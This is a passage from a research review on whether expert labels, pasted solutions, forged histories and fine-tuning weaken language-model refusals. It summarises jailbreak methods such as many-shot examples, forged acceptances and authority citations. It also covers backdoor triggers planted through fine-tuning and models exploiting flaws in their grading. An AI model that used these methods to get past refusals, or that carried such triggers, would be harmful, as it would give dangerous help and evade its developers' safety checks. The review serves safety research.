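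The effect generally grew with rank. The table shows how the endorsements changed the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on one medical exam, where it scored 54.3% without a hint.

| Endorser | Correct endorsement | Misleading endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 points | −3.3 points |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 points | −9.3 points |
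| Board-certified physician | +38.1 points | −35.6 points |

Most of the harm came from the last step, from chief resident to physician. Misleading text attributed to a chief resident lowered the model's accuracy by 9.3 points, and attributing it to a physician lowered accuracy by almost four times as much. The physician label also made the model more certain of its answers overall, even though more of them were wrong.

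Unexpectedly, a correct hint from a first-year student lowered accuracy more than a wrong one did. On the same exam, a wrong hint from a first-year student raised Qwen 2.5 14B's accuracy by 18.1 points. The wrong hint can't have taught the model anything, so adding a line to the prompt must have changed the score in some other way. Comparing hints from people of different ranks is therefore more reliable than comparing a hint with no hint. Qwen 2.5 14B scored 24.4 points lower when the wrong hint came from a physician instead of a first-year student.

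Mammen and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are about as susceptible as others, but their method can't establish this because they read the probabilities of the answer letters without letting the models write out any reasoning. Without a hint, Qwen3 4B Thinking scored 25.7% on this exam, about the same as guessing among four options. If it had been allowed to reason, it might have been better at resisting the physician's answer, or it might have found arguments for it.

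Writing style can also signal expertise without any label. The researchers wrote correct answers in different styles, from a professor's to a high-school student's, without saying who had written them. They subtracted the average activations for the high-school style from those for the professor style to get an expertise direction. Removing this direction while a model answered made it less likely to follow a misleading physician. The models seem to represent expert style and expert titles in partly the same way.

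If the solutions in a test already sound expert, adding the label "from an expert" may change little, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that expertise has no effect. A better test would vary the label and the writing style independently, including expert-sounding solutions without the label and amateurish ones with it. All versions would need the same technical content.

### A student and a professor repeat a false statement

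People often mention a false belief while asking a model for something else. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested this with 537 false statements in five languages. In one prompt, a student preparing for an exam asked seven models for search terms related to the statement. In another, a professor asked for academic papers on it. Some versions credited the statement to a source, such as the student's textbook or a friend.

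The models called the statement false or more gently cast doubt on it in 65.3% of responses. They objected less often when the statement came from a textbook than when it came from a friend. When they objected, they tended to say plainly that the statement was wrong more often to the student than to the professor.

The comparison between sources is stronger than the one between the professor and the student, because only the source changes. The professor asked for a list of papers and the student asked for a list of study resources, and a list of papers may leave less room for a correction. Having the professor ask for study resources too would show whether rank matters.

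These models often went along with statements that they could identify as false. Most of them objected more often when a user asked directly whether a statement was true than when the same statement appeared inside a request for resources. A model that doesn't object may therefore still be able to identify the statement as false. The same could be true of some flips in the trivia experiment, where a model may have repeated the source's answer because the prompt seemed to call for it.

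### From believing a source to dropping a refusal

None of these three studies measured whether models gave harmful help. A label can change a model's answer to a trivia question, but a safety refusal usually doesn't depend on which answer is right. A model can treat a set of instructions as correct and refuse to repeat them for that reason.

The earlier calculation weighed the benefit of helping a legitimate asker against the harm of helping a malicious one. A more accurate answer increases both. If both double, the decision stays the same, but if harm depends more on accuracy than benefit does, the model should refuse more often. The label is not evidence of how likely the asker is to be malicious.

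A trusted source should weaken a refusal when it supplies a fact that the refusal depends on. For example, a model might refuse to help someone into a locked account until a verified record shows that the account is theirs. Instruction priority, which settles whose instructions a model should follow, is therefore not a complete defence. As Kumar and Chopra point out, a model could ignore a document's instructions and still believe its false account of the task. But the label "expert-level" describes the quality of the solutions, and few safety refusals depend on that.

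The two kinds of behaviour also do not always occur together in practice. Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked their five models 346 harmful questions, with and without documents containing the answers. The table compares how often the models answered correctly in each case.

| Model | Harmless questions, answer in documents | Harmful questions, no documents | Harmful questions, answer in documents |
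|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 91.9% | 10.4% | 41.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90.1% | 25.7% | 74.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.8% | 6.4% | 41.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 84.4% | 26.0% | 90.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.4% | 15.9% | 82.9% |

All five models used the documents well on harmless questions, but they differed greatly on harmful ones. Phi-4 was the best at using documents in general, yet it gave the fewest correct answers to harmful questions when the documents contained the answers. Models that were better at using documents in general tended to answer fewer harmful questions correctly (correlation −0.70). Five models are too few to establish a trend, but these results don't suggest that trusting supplied text more makes a model refuse less.

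Supplying the answer in documents made every model much more likely to give it. Part of the increase reflects knowledge, since a model willing to answer without the documents may have got the answer wrong. But automated safety judges also rated more responses as harmful in all five models, so the documents did more than correct mistakes. The experiment didn't vary how the prompt described the documents, so we can't tell whether calling the answer expert-level would add to the effect.

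### Does retrieved text weaken refusals because models trust it?

Other studies have found that refusals weaken when models can look things up. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that five models refused 95% to 98% of one set of harmful prompts on their own and 68% to 86% when they could search Wikipedia. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B gave unsafe responses 0.3% of the time without documents and 7.9% with safe documents.

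Trust in the text is an unlikely explanation for all of these results. Yu and colleagues found that most of the drop in Llama 3.2 3B's refusals occurred with just one retrieved document. Improving the search so that it found 50% of the relevant documents instead of 17% didn't make the model less safe, and on some measures made it slightly safer. If trust in good sources caused the drop, better sources should have lowered refusals further. The researchers suggest instead that retrieval makes the model treat the question as a request to summarize information, or that instructions to search and answer compete with its safety training.

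The second suggestion fits the results from *RAG-Safety-Bench*, where the prompts supplied documents without asking the model to search for them. Irrelevant documents made all five models safer, partly because the models more often wrote that the documents didn't contain the answer. Documents that were on topic but lacked the answer left most models near or below their usual rate of harmful responses, but raised the rate in Qwen 2.5 7B. In one case, that model wrote that the documents didn't answer the question and then gave harmful steps from memory.

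Supplied text can also make models refuse more. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) found that harmful passages among the retrieved documents can trigger refusals of harmless questions. Expert solutions to a sensitive problem might have the same effect, because they give the model more alarming material than the question alone would.

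Testers need to record why a model refused. Phi-4 refused one harmful question as inappropriate when it had no documents, but cited a lack of information when it had irrelevant ones. Only the first response shows that the model refused because of the harm. The stated reason can also reflect a difference inside the model. In a matched pair of prompts from *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, adding the knowledge-specific part of the refusal direction made the responses talk more about missing knowledge, while adding the safety-specific part made them talk more about harm.

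### Labels on harmful requests

The closest evidence on source labels and refusals comes from jailbreaks that cite authorities. *The Dark Side of Trust* (2024) reports that models complied more with harmful requests citing academic papers or code repositories than with ones citing blogs or news articles. This suggests that citing a more respected source can weaken refusals, at least in models of that time and in prompts designed as attacks. A prompt that honestly labels pasted solutions as expert-level would usually lack the other elements of such an attack, so the label's effect could be much smaller.

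Authority can also increase refusals. In experiments by Kucherenko and colleagues, models refused more harmless requests when the user's legal role was stated. The researchers suggest that these requests were already close to what models had learned to refuse, and that stating the role was enough to trigger a refusal. A source label on a sensitive document might have the same effect. These results don't contradict the jailbreak study, which labelled the cited material rather than the user. Together, the studies show that authority's effect on factual answers is a poor guide to whether it will increase or reduce refusals.

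Two arXiv searches in December 2026 found no work relating the source direction to the refusal direction. Removing each direction in both settings would be more informative than measuring the angle between them. The angle alone would not be enough, because the source and user directions are almost parallel in some models but still have different effects.

A tester would give one open model harmful requests paired with labelled solutions, and trivia questions paired with a misleading source labelled as verified. Removing the source direction should restore correct trivia answers. If it also restores refusals that the label had weakened, the label was working through trust in the source. If the model still refuses less often, the solutions themselves or the changed task are more likely causes. As a check, the tester would also remove the refusal direction from the trivia prompts, which should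 leave factual answers largely unchanged.

The experiment should also remove the source direction when the same model receives the harmful requests with unlabelled solutions. Otherwise, an increase in refusals might only mean that removing the direction makes the model refuse more in general. Qwen3.5 would be a sensible choice because its source direction has a strong and fairly specific effect, whereas a negative result in Gemma-4 would mean little.

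## Solutions and earlier answers already in the conversation

Worked answers in a prompt can change a model's next answer whether or not anyone labels them. If a prompt lists a few English words with their French translations, a model will usually translate the next English word without being asked. This is in-context learning, in which the model picks up a task from examples in the prompt without changing its weights. Solutions labelled as expert-level would have this effect too.

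Solutions could weaken a refusal by setting a pattern of full answers, or by supplying technical content that the model can adapt. Their effect may also depend on who appears to have written them. Each message a chat model receives is marked with a role, such as user or assistant. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) explain in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* that training teaches a model that text in the assistant's role shows its own behaviour, while text in the user's role may contain anything. A solution that a user pastes in is user text, whereas earlier answers that set a pattern usually appear as the model's own, even when someone has forged them.

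### Long runs of examples

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, placed many invented exchanges, in which an assistant answered harmful questions, before a harmful request. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a plain-language summary of the work, models would probably still refuse after a handful of exchanges. Harmful answers became more likely as the number grew, in tests of up to 256. For n examples, the trend followed a power law:

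$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K.$$

P is the probability of a particular harmful response, C and K are constants, and α measures how quickly the model learns from the examples. If C were 10, α were 0.3 and K were 0, P would be about 0.005% after one example, 1.3% after 16 and 15% after 256. Performance on harmless tasks improved in the same way, which suggests that ordinary in-context learning also produced the harmful responses.

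Safety training in 2024 lowered the starting probability of a harmful response but left α almost unchanged, so a long enough prompt could still jailbreak the model. Ackerman and Panickssery later fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 training examples, including conversations in which the assistant went back to refusing after a run of bad answers. This greatly flattened the trend with prompt length and nearly eliminated jailbreaks at the longest prompts tested, which held up to 48 examples. The model also refused fewer harmless requests after the training.

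Other defences don't change the model's weights. Anthropic screened and modified prompts before they reached the model, which in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, found that on tasks with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic, OpenAI's o1 models followed misleading examples less often when they reasoned for longer. Results for harmful requests were mixed, partly because it was often unclear whether an answer broke the rules.

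Some larger models are also harder to jailbreak with in-context examples. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that attacks with 256 examples and no added defence succeeded 10.7% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% against DeepSeek-V3. Attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 63.5% of the time with far fewer examples.

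It is unclear whether examples have less effect when they appear as user text, as pasted solutions would. When Ackerman and Panickssery replaced the real role markers with made-up ones, jailbreaks of the original Llama model disappeared in three of four datasets. But when Anil and colleagues changed the dialogue format in other ways, such as swapping the two speakers' markers, the examples seemed to become more effective.

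### Forged acceptances and refusals

Few ordinary conversations contain hundreds of examples, so shorter histories are more relevant to pasted solutions. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, 3R-Bench, from 150 real questions on a security forum. Three experts classed 50 as benign, 50 as ambiguous and 50 as high-risk.

The researchers gave eight models the ambiguous requests in three ways: directly, after a forged history in which the assistant had twice accepted the same request, and after a forged history in which it had twice refused. They counted a response as compliance only if it gave the requested capability without holding back anything important. They recorded partial help, refusals and provider blocks separately.

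| Model (50 requests each) | Asked directly | After acceptance | After refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 96% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 70% | 78% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60% | 70% | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 50% | 58% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66% | 72% | 40% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| GLM-5 | 76% | 94% | 38% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| All 400 pairs | 75.3% | 81.0% | 57.8% |

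Accepted precedents hardly reduced outright refusals, because they were already rare. The models refused 9 of the 400 requests when asked directly and 7 after an accepted precedent. Most of the extra compliance replaced partial answers, which fell from 76 to 57. After refused precedents, refusals rose to 35 and partial answers to 128.

The rise after acceptance is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 10.25 percentage points, and the rise did not reappear in a repeat with 20 requests, five models and three responses per condition. In the repeat, compliance was 93.0% for direct requests, 90.0% after an acceptance and 74.3% after a refusal.

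GPT-5.6 Sol graded the responses, although it was also one of the models tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with 60 of 64 grades, and three experts, after discussion, confirmed all 200 grades they reviewed.

A control with 20 ambiguous requests tested whether an earlier answer had to concern the same task to increase compliance. With 160 pairs per condition, models complied 67 times after the assistant had refused, 108 times after it had accepted an unrelated task (a password reset), and 123 times after it had accepted the related task. Compared with a refusal, the unrelated acceptance therefore added 41 compliant responses and the related one added 56.

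This doesn't show that unrelated help weakens refusals, because the control had no direct condition. Refused precedents may have lowered compliance while the unrelated acceptance had no effect or lowered it slightly. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, found that all nine models tested complied less with a request after answering one harmless question, with drops of 3.7 to 34.5 points. Those requests asked for a negative opinion about a type of institution, so the result may not carry over to cybersecurity.

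### Why refusals had the larger effect

Compliance started at 75.3%, so it had more room to fall than to rise, which explains part of the difference. Refusals still had the larger effect when measured in odds, which have no upper limit. A refused precedent divided the odds of compliance by 2.2, while an accepted one multiplied them by 1.4.

A refusal may also be stronger evidence than an acceptance about how to respond. Models already helped with most of these requests, so an earlier acceptance only confirmed what they would probably have done anyway, while an earlier refusal suggested that they should decline. This would matter most for questionable requests, which is consistent with models still complying with 397 of 400 benign requests after an earlier refusal. The forged user also repeated a request that the assistant had just refused, which may have looked like pressure. Yang and colleagues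 didn't test these explanations separately.

Chen and colleagues offer another explanation. Safety training teaches a model to give similar refusals to many kinds of harmful request, so one example of a refusal may shift the model's activations strongly in a single direction. Harmful answers vary more and may shift the activations less consistently. In their test, a single refused example placed after the user's request cut the attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 63.5% to 4.2%, despite 32 harmful examples earlier in the prompt.

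The position of that refusal mattered a great deal, since placing it at the start of the prompt left the success rate at 58.0%. The theory that the refusal changes how the model represents the request also needs revision, because in models like Llama, text cannot affect the activations of anything before it. The refusal must instead act when the model begins its answer. Position can't explain the 3R-Bench difference, because accepted and refused precedents were in the same place.

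Earlier refusals don't always lower compliance. Jordan got models to refuse an extreme request and then asked for a milder version. Compared with asking for the milder version directly, this raised Claude Opus 5's compliance from 29.3% to 65.8% but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24.7% to 1.7%. A model can help with a milder request without contradicting its refusal, whereas 3R-Bench repeated the request unchanged. With requests from public benchmarks, which mostly asked for usable content such as instructions or code, no model's compliance rose significantly, and Opus 5's fell by 13.3 points.

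### Breaking a task into steps

Gradual escalation is a known way to jailbreak models. Chen and colleagues report that one such attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 46% of cases on one test set and 100% on another. The step-by-step dialogues in 3R-Bench had the opposite effect. They asked for an explanation, then a feasibility assessment, then a limited demonstration, and finally another version. Across 75 requests and eight models, compliance fell from 74.2% (445 of 600) to 57.2% (343 of 600), while refusals rose from 23 to 162.

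The earlier steps may have made the overall aim easier to recognize. Of the 105 responses that changed from compliance to refusal, 54% referred to the earlier conversation, compared with 5% of the 298 that remained compliant. These figures come from a keyword search that the researchers designed afterwards and did not validate. Compliance with benign requests also fell, from 199 to 180 of 200, so better recognition of harm can't be the whole explanation.

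The final request also changed, from the forum user's original question in the direct condition to a request for another demonstration in the dialogue. Jordan's results suggest that this matters. Jordan took 265 requests for usable content, each of which a model had sometimes refused, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. Models answered 263 of the rewritten requests every time. Some of the fall in 3R-Bench may therefore be due to the change in the final request. The dialogues in 3R-Bench were also fixed, whereas an attacker would adjust to the model's replies.

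Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 together complied 113 fewer times in the dialogues than in response to direct requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol complied 15 more times and GPT-5.6 Terra 7 more. The provider's filter had blocked 19 direct requests to Sol and 10 to Terra, but it blocked none in the dialogues. This difference could explain both increases without any change in how readily the models refused.

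### An earlier answer and a favour

Two conditions of the persuasion study by Meincke and colleagues put worked answers into the conversation. In one, the commitment condition, the assistant had already answered an easier, related request. It then complied with the harder request 83% of the time, compared with 47% when that request came alone. Jordan describes the earlier compliance as scripted, so it is closer to a fabricated example than to a choice by the model.

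The 36-point rise can't be attributed to a single change, because the treatment added an acceptance, a worked answer to a similar problem and more text, while the control had no earlier exchange. Extra conversation alone probably didn't cause the rise, because in GPT-5 mini, one of the three models in the persuasion study, compliance with Jordan's opinion requests fell from 46.0% to 11.5% when the model answered a harmless factual question beforehand. The earlier answer may need to resemble the help the user wants next.

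In both versions of the reciprocity prompt, the user supplied a worked answer to an easier request. In the control, the user said they had photographed the instructions for the model, and in the treatment, they said they had written them out by hand. Compliance was 24% in the control and 31% in the treatment. Because both versions included a solution, the 7-point difference measures the effect of making the favour sound more generous, not the effect of receiving a solution.

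Comparing the controls from the two conditions comes closer to that. In the published examples, the commitment control is the bare request, and the reciprocity control is the same request after a photographed solution to an easier one. On the same models and substances, compliance was 47% for the bare request and 24% with the photographed solution. A solution from the user may have lowered compliance, even though compliance was much higher when the assistant's turn contained an answer to the same easier request.

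The researchers did not plan this comparison, and the photographed instructions may have seemed suspicious for reasons unrelated to their content. The comparison is still a reason not to treat pasted solutions and earlier assistant answers as equivalent.

### The missing expert label

A test of the title question has to vary both whether the prompt contains a solution and whether the prompt carries an expert label. The table classifies the experiments by these two factors.

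| | No expert label | Expert label |
|---|---|---|
| No solution | Direct requests in 3R-Bench; commitment control | No experiment |
| Solution present | Accepted precedents in 3R-Bench; commitment treatment; both reciprocity prompts; long runs of examples | No experiment |

Comparisons within the left column can show at most the effect of a solution or an earlier answer. Adding the effect of a famous scientist asking a question, or a verified source stating a fact, would not give a valid estimate for labelled solutions, because neither cue describes a solution.

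Even with the right cue, adding percentage points could mislead. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, modelled how examples combine with another influence on a model. In simplified notation, after N examples the log-odds of a behaviour are

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + s + \gamma N^{\beta}.$$

Here b is the model's starting tendency, s is a constant shift, and γ and β describe how evidence from examples accumulates. In their experiments, the shift came from adding a direction to the model's activations. The formula predicted the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B with a correlation of 0.98 on held-out data, but the main tests measured whether the model agreed with statements typical of a persona, not whether it refused. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) similarly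 predicted when examples would bring back behaviour that training had suppressed.

An expert label might add a constant to the log-odds, or it might raise γ so that each solution counts for more. The next table compares these possibilities using invented values. It sets b = −4, γ = 1 and β = 0.5, and the label either adds 1 to the log-odds or raises γ to 1.25.

| Number of solutions | Compliance without a label | Label adds a constant shift | Label strengthens each solution |
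|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 4.7% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 11.9% | 26.9% | 18.2% |
| 16 | 50.0% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 64 | 98.2% | 99.3% | 99.8% |

A label that shifts the log-odds of compliance by a constant amount raises compliance by 3 points with no solutions, 23 points with 16 and 1 point with 64. A test with only one number of solutions could therefore make the same label seem to have a large effect or almost none. The two kinds of label also give identical results with 16 solutions. A prompt that promises expert solutions but contains none would help tell them apart, because only a constant shift would raise compliance there.

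## Fine-tuned models: weaker refusals and phrases that act as triggers

If fine-tuning data contains a label, the model can learn a lasting link between certain wording and certain behaviour, but fine-tuning can also weaken refusals without a label.

### How harmless training can weaken refusals

In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that fine-tuning a safety-trained model can make it less safe even when the people training it don't intend this. A likely reason is that ordinary fine-tuning data contains no refusals. Training makes the example answers more probable, so if every example is a helpful answer to a harmless request, every update favours helping and none reinforces declining harmful requests. In some models, such as OLMo-3, refusal also depends on a narrow internal signal that forms late in training, so a small change could disturb it.

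As with authority cues, the same shift in the odds of compliance would raise the compliance rate by more percentage points for borderline requests than for ones the model almost always refuses. A test that used only extreme requests could therefore miss most of the drop in refusals.

### Models trained on drunk text

For *In Vino Veritas and Vulnerabilities*, Shetty, Joshi and Kanhere (2026) collected about 57,000 training messages that people had apparently written while drunk, which were crude but mostly not harmful. They tested five models from 2023 and 2024 on 100 harmful requests. Some models received only a prompt telling them to write like a drunk person. Others were fine-tuned on the messages or trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded drunk-sounding text.

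| Model | Prompt only | Fine-tuned on drunk text | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 45% | Blocked by OpenAI's checks | Not available |
| GPT-4 | 21% | 41% | Not available |
| Llama 2 7B | 31% | 51% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 63% | 35% |
| Mistral 7B | 90% | 74% | 53% |

The figures are compliance rates. Fine-tuning produced more compliance than the prompt in GPT-4 and Llama 2, but less in Llama 3.1 and Mistral. The fine-tuned models also received an added instruction with each request, so their rates combine the effects of training and prompting. To isolate the effect of training, a tester would need to give the original model the same instruction.

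The study's privacy test is easier to interpret because it has a baseline. Markovic (2026), in *“Drunk” AI is terrible at keeping secrets*, reports that the original GPT-4 judged it acceptable to reveal a secret in 6% of scenarios. The rate was 54% when a prompt told the model to act drunk and 75% after fine-tuning. The prompt alone raised the rate by 48 percentage points, compared with 69 for fine-tuning. Approving of a leak differs from complying with a harmful request, but the comparison shows that a prompt can produce much of an apparent training effect.

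Removing the toxic messages from the training data, about 11,000 in all, slightly raised compliance with harmful requests, so they weren't the main cause of the effect. Fine-tuning on ordinary dialogue with added typing errors had much less effect than fine-tuning on drunk text, so bad spelling wasn't the main cause either. Shetty and colleagues attribute the effect to a combination of messy style and uninhibited behaviour.

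If models pick up the attitude of whoever seems to have written their training data, expert solutions should have a different effect from drunk messages. An expert might seem careful, which could protect refusals, or might seem like someone who always gives a complete answer, which could weaken them. The drunk-text rates are therefore a poor guide to how expert data would affect refusals.

### Inoculation prompting

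Fine-tuning can also tie a behaviour to particular wording. Much of the evidence comes from inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for an unwanted behaviour, then remove it when the model is in use. The training examples show the behaviour as a response to the instruction, so training does less to make the model behave that way in general. Two teams published papers on the method in October 2025.

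In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions answered in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model picked up both habits. When every training example included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model later answered other questions in English, but still often in capitals.

The method also reduced emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more broadly. A single system prompt describing the assistant as malicious greatly reduced the broader misbehaviour for all three datasets used: insecure code, answers that exploited flaws in their grading, and unpopular tastes in art and music.

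The meaning of the instruction mattered. In the insecure-code experiment, a meaningless string did not protect the model, and neither did a placebo that resembled a working instruction but did not mention errors in the code. This suggests that an expert label would absorb only what the model already associates with expertise, such as rigour or detail, so it would absorb compliance with harmful requests only if the model associated that with expertise too.

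Models can acquire such associations from earlier training, but not reliably. Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5 7B that a persona called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. They then fine-tuned it on capitalized Spanish answers, with one of the names in the system prompt. Bob's name worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish, but Alice's name had a much weaker effect than an instruction to use capitals.

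### A note that the supplied solution is correct

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) includes an experiment unusually close to the case of labelled solutions. The team fine-tuned Gemma 2B on conversations in which a user proposed a solution to a problem about greatest common divisors. The solution was always correct, and the assistant praised the user before working through the problem. This training made the model sycophantic, so that it also confirmed wrong solutions.

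The researchers then added a note to the training prompts telling the model that the user's solution was correct, or that it should behave as though it were. Training with most versions of this note made the model less likely to confirm wrong solutions when the note was absent at test time. When the researchers included one such note at test time, models trained with and without it confirmed wrong solutions at similar rates, so the training had not made that note a stronger trigger for sycophancy.

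The experiment is only indirect evidence about training on solutions labelled as expert-level, because the note presented the solution as correct without identifying who wrote it, and the experiment measured sycophancy rather than refusals. Replacing "behave" with "respond" in one version of the note also removed much of the benefit, and the effect of an expert label might be equally sensitive to small changes in wording.

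Wichers and colleagues did measure compliance with harmful requests in some of their other models. Compared with training on the same data without an inoculation phrase, compliance rose in Qwen 2.5 7B, fell slightly in Qwen 2 7B and Mixtral, and did not change significantly in models trained on toxic Reddit replies. A phrase added during training can therefore make a model refuse harmful requests more or less often. Unlike an expert label, the phrases in these experiments were explicit requests for bad behaviour.

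### Behaviour that returns under related prompts

A model that no longer shows a behaviour in ordinary tests may still show it when given a certain cue. *Conditional misalignment* looked for such cues after several treatments meant to prevent emergent misalignment. The table shows how often models trained partly or wholly on insecure code gave misaligned answers to open questions, such as how to make money quickly.

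| Model and fine-tuning data | Ordinary test | Test with a related cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 harmless chats | Near zero | 0.41% |

In the first row, the cue was a statement that the answer was for a class. GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same statement, so the educational wording alone did not cause the effect. In the other rows, the cue was an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. Neither cue asked for anything harmful.

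Inoculated models also responded to cues their developers would not have expected. After GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code under a system prompt that described the model as malicious, it gave misaligned answers even when the test prompt asked it to be truthful or honest. The same requests had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

Another experiment trained models on 90 harmless questions with answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as his favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The biographical examples all used a distinctive answer format. When test prompts used that format, models trained without inoculation gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculating the models with a prompt about roleplay nearly eliminated this in nine of ten models, but adding that prompt at test time raised the rate to almost 100%. A prompt telling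 the model never to adopt an unexpected character also brought the persona back.

The negated prompt shares words with the inoculation prompt but has the opposite meaning, so the models were responding at least partly to wording. If an expert label became a trigger in the same way, a statement that the solutions did not come from an expert might also act as a trigger. The results varied widely, however. Under one related prompt, some models never gave the name and others gave it up to 90% of the time. With a different inoculation prompt, only very similar wording brought the persona back.

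The effect also depended on who wrote the training answers. *Conditional misalignment* fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers under an inoculation prompt. When that prompt was used again after training, 11.6% of the model's answers were misaligned if the original GPT-4.1 had written the training answers, and 21.6% if another model had. After training on GPT-4.1's own answers, related and opposite prompts produced no misaligned answers. Human experts' solutions would usually differ from what the model would have written, so training on them may carry a higher risk of this kind.

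Training DeepSeek-V3.1 on answers that another model wrote with reasoning also seemed to help, but most of the improvement came from something other than the reasoning text, possibly the empty reasoning tags or differences in the answers themselves. The rate under the inoculation prompt was 18.4% after training on answers written without reasoning and 3.1% when the training data included the reasoning. When the researchers deleted the reasoning and kept only the final answers, the rate was 6.3%.

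These rates don't measure refusals. A model that gives bad advice in reply to an innocent question may still refuse a plainly harmful request, and one that accepts harmful requests may otherwise behave well.

### The same prompts before and after fine-tuning

A cue might raise misbehaviour because of what it says, even without fine-tuning. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tested this with NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model. They invented a token and trained the model on documents about AI systems that misbehave only in a mode marked by that token. They then fine-tuned the model on risky financial, medical and sports advice, with the token in every system prompt.

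The test prompts left the token out. Three of them said that the assistant was in quarantine, sandbox or simulation mode, and the default prompt didn't mention a mode.

| Test prompt | Risky advice, before fine-tuning | Other misbehaviour, before | Risky advice, after fine-tuning | Other misbehaviour, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0% | 2% | 21% | 17% |
| Quarantine mode | 0% | 2% | 51% | 37% |
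| Sandbox mode | 0% | 2% | 38% | 27% |
| Simulation mode | 0% | 2% | 43% | 33% |

Before fine-tuning on risky advice, the choice of prompt made no difference. Afterwards, the word "quarantine" raised risky advice by 30 points and other misbehaviour by 20, so the wording alone can't explain the increase.

This control shows that fine-tuning was necessary, but not which part of it mattered. Training on risky advice without the token might also have made the model more sensitive to words like "sandbox". Testing this would require training another model on the same advice with a plain system prompt, then giving it the same cues.

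O'Brien and colleagues also tested a model whose fine-tuning prompts contained the token's name but which was never trained on the documents explaining it. When the test prompts omitted the name, the model gave risky advice 49% of the time and showed other misbehaviour 41% of the time. A label with no established meaning therefore didn't confine the behaviour to prompts containing it, which agrees with the placebo results from Tan and colleagues. The measure of other misbehaviour averages a test of 313 forbidden requests with five other tests, so it can't isolate a change in refusals.

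### Clean data that creates a trigger

Even an arbitrary label can become a trigger if the data contains a suitable contrast. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a copy of Qwen3 8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy, fine-tuned on these lists, never answered in German, even when the prompt mentioned Michael.

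The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael and never answered in German to the control prompts. Extra training on the original 5,000 lists had no such effect. Removing the names from all the data stopped the behaviour in each of nine versions of the experiment.

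This is a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger appears. The clean lists created it by showing the model what changed when Michael's name was absent. Without them, the name and the task always appeared together, so the training data didn't show which one went with the hidden trait.

The effect also appeared without hidden signals in lists of numbers. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 600 examples that paired Michael's name with outdated bird names, it adopted a 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 examples of modern bird names for other users raised the rate to 71.9%.

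Clarke and colleagues also applied the idea to inoculation prompting. In their harmful examples, an instruction told an assistant to care only about its grade, and the assistant exploited flaws in the grading. Their clean examples were the original model's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary assistant prompt. Every training set contained 970 examples.

When Qwen3 8B was fine-tuned only on harmful examples, it gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% for the original model. When only 20% of the examples were harmful, the rate was 15.7%. Under the ordinary prompt, the rate was 4.5%, so a standard safety test would have shown almost nothing wrong.

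The clean data had to resemble the harmful data. Under the inoculation prompt, the misbehaviour rate was 9.7% when general instructions replaced the clean data, 8.8% with coding instructions, 7.6% with science and logic questions, and 6.0% with maths word problems. The last two rates are close to the 6.7% from harmful examples alone. The rates come from the checkpoint at which each model misbehaved most, so they probably overstate how often a finished model would misbehave.

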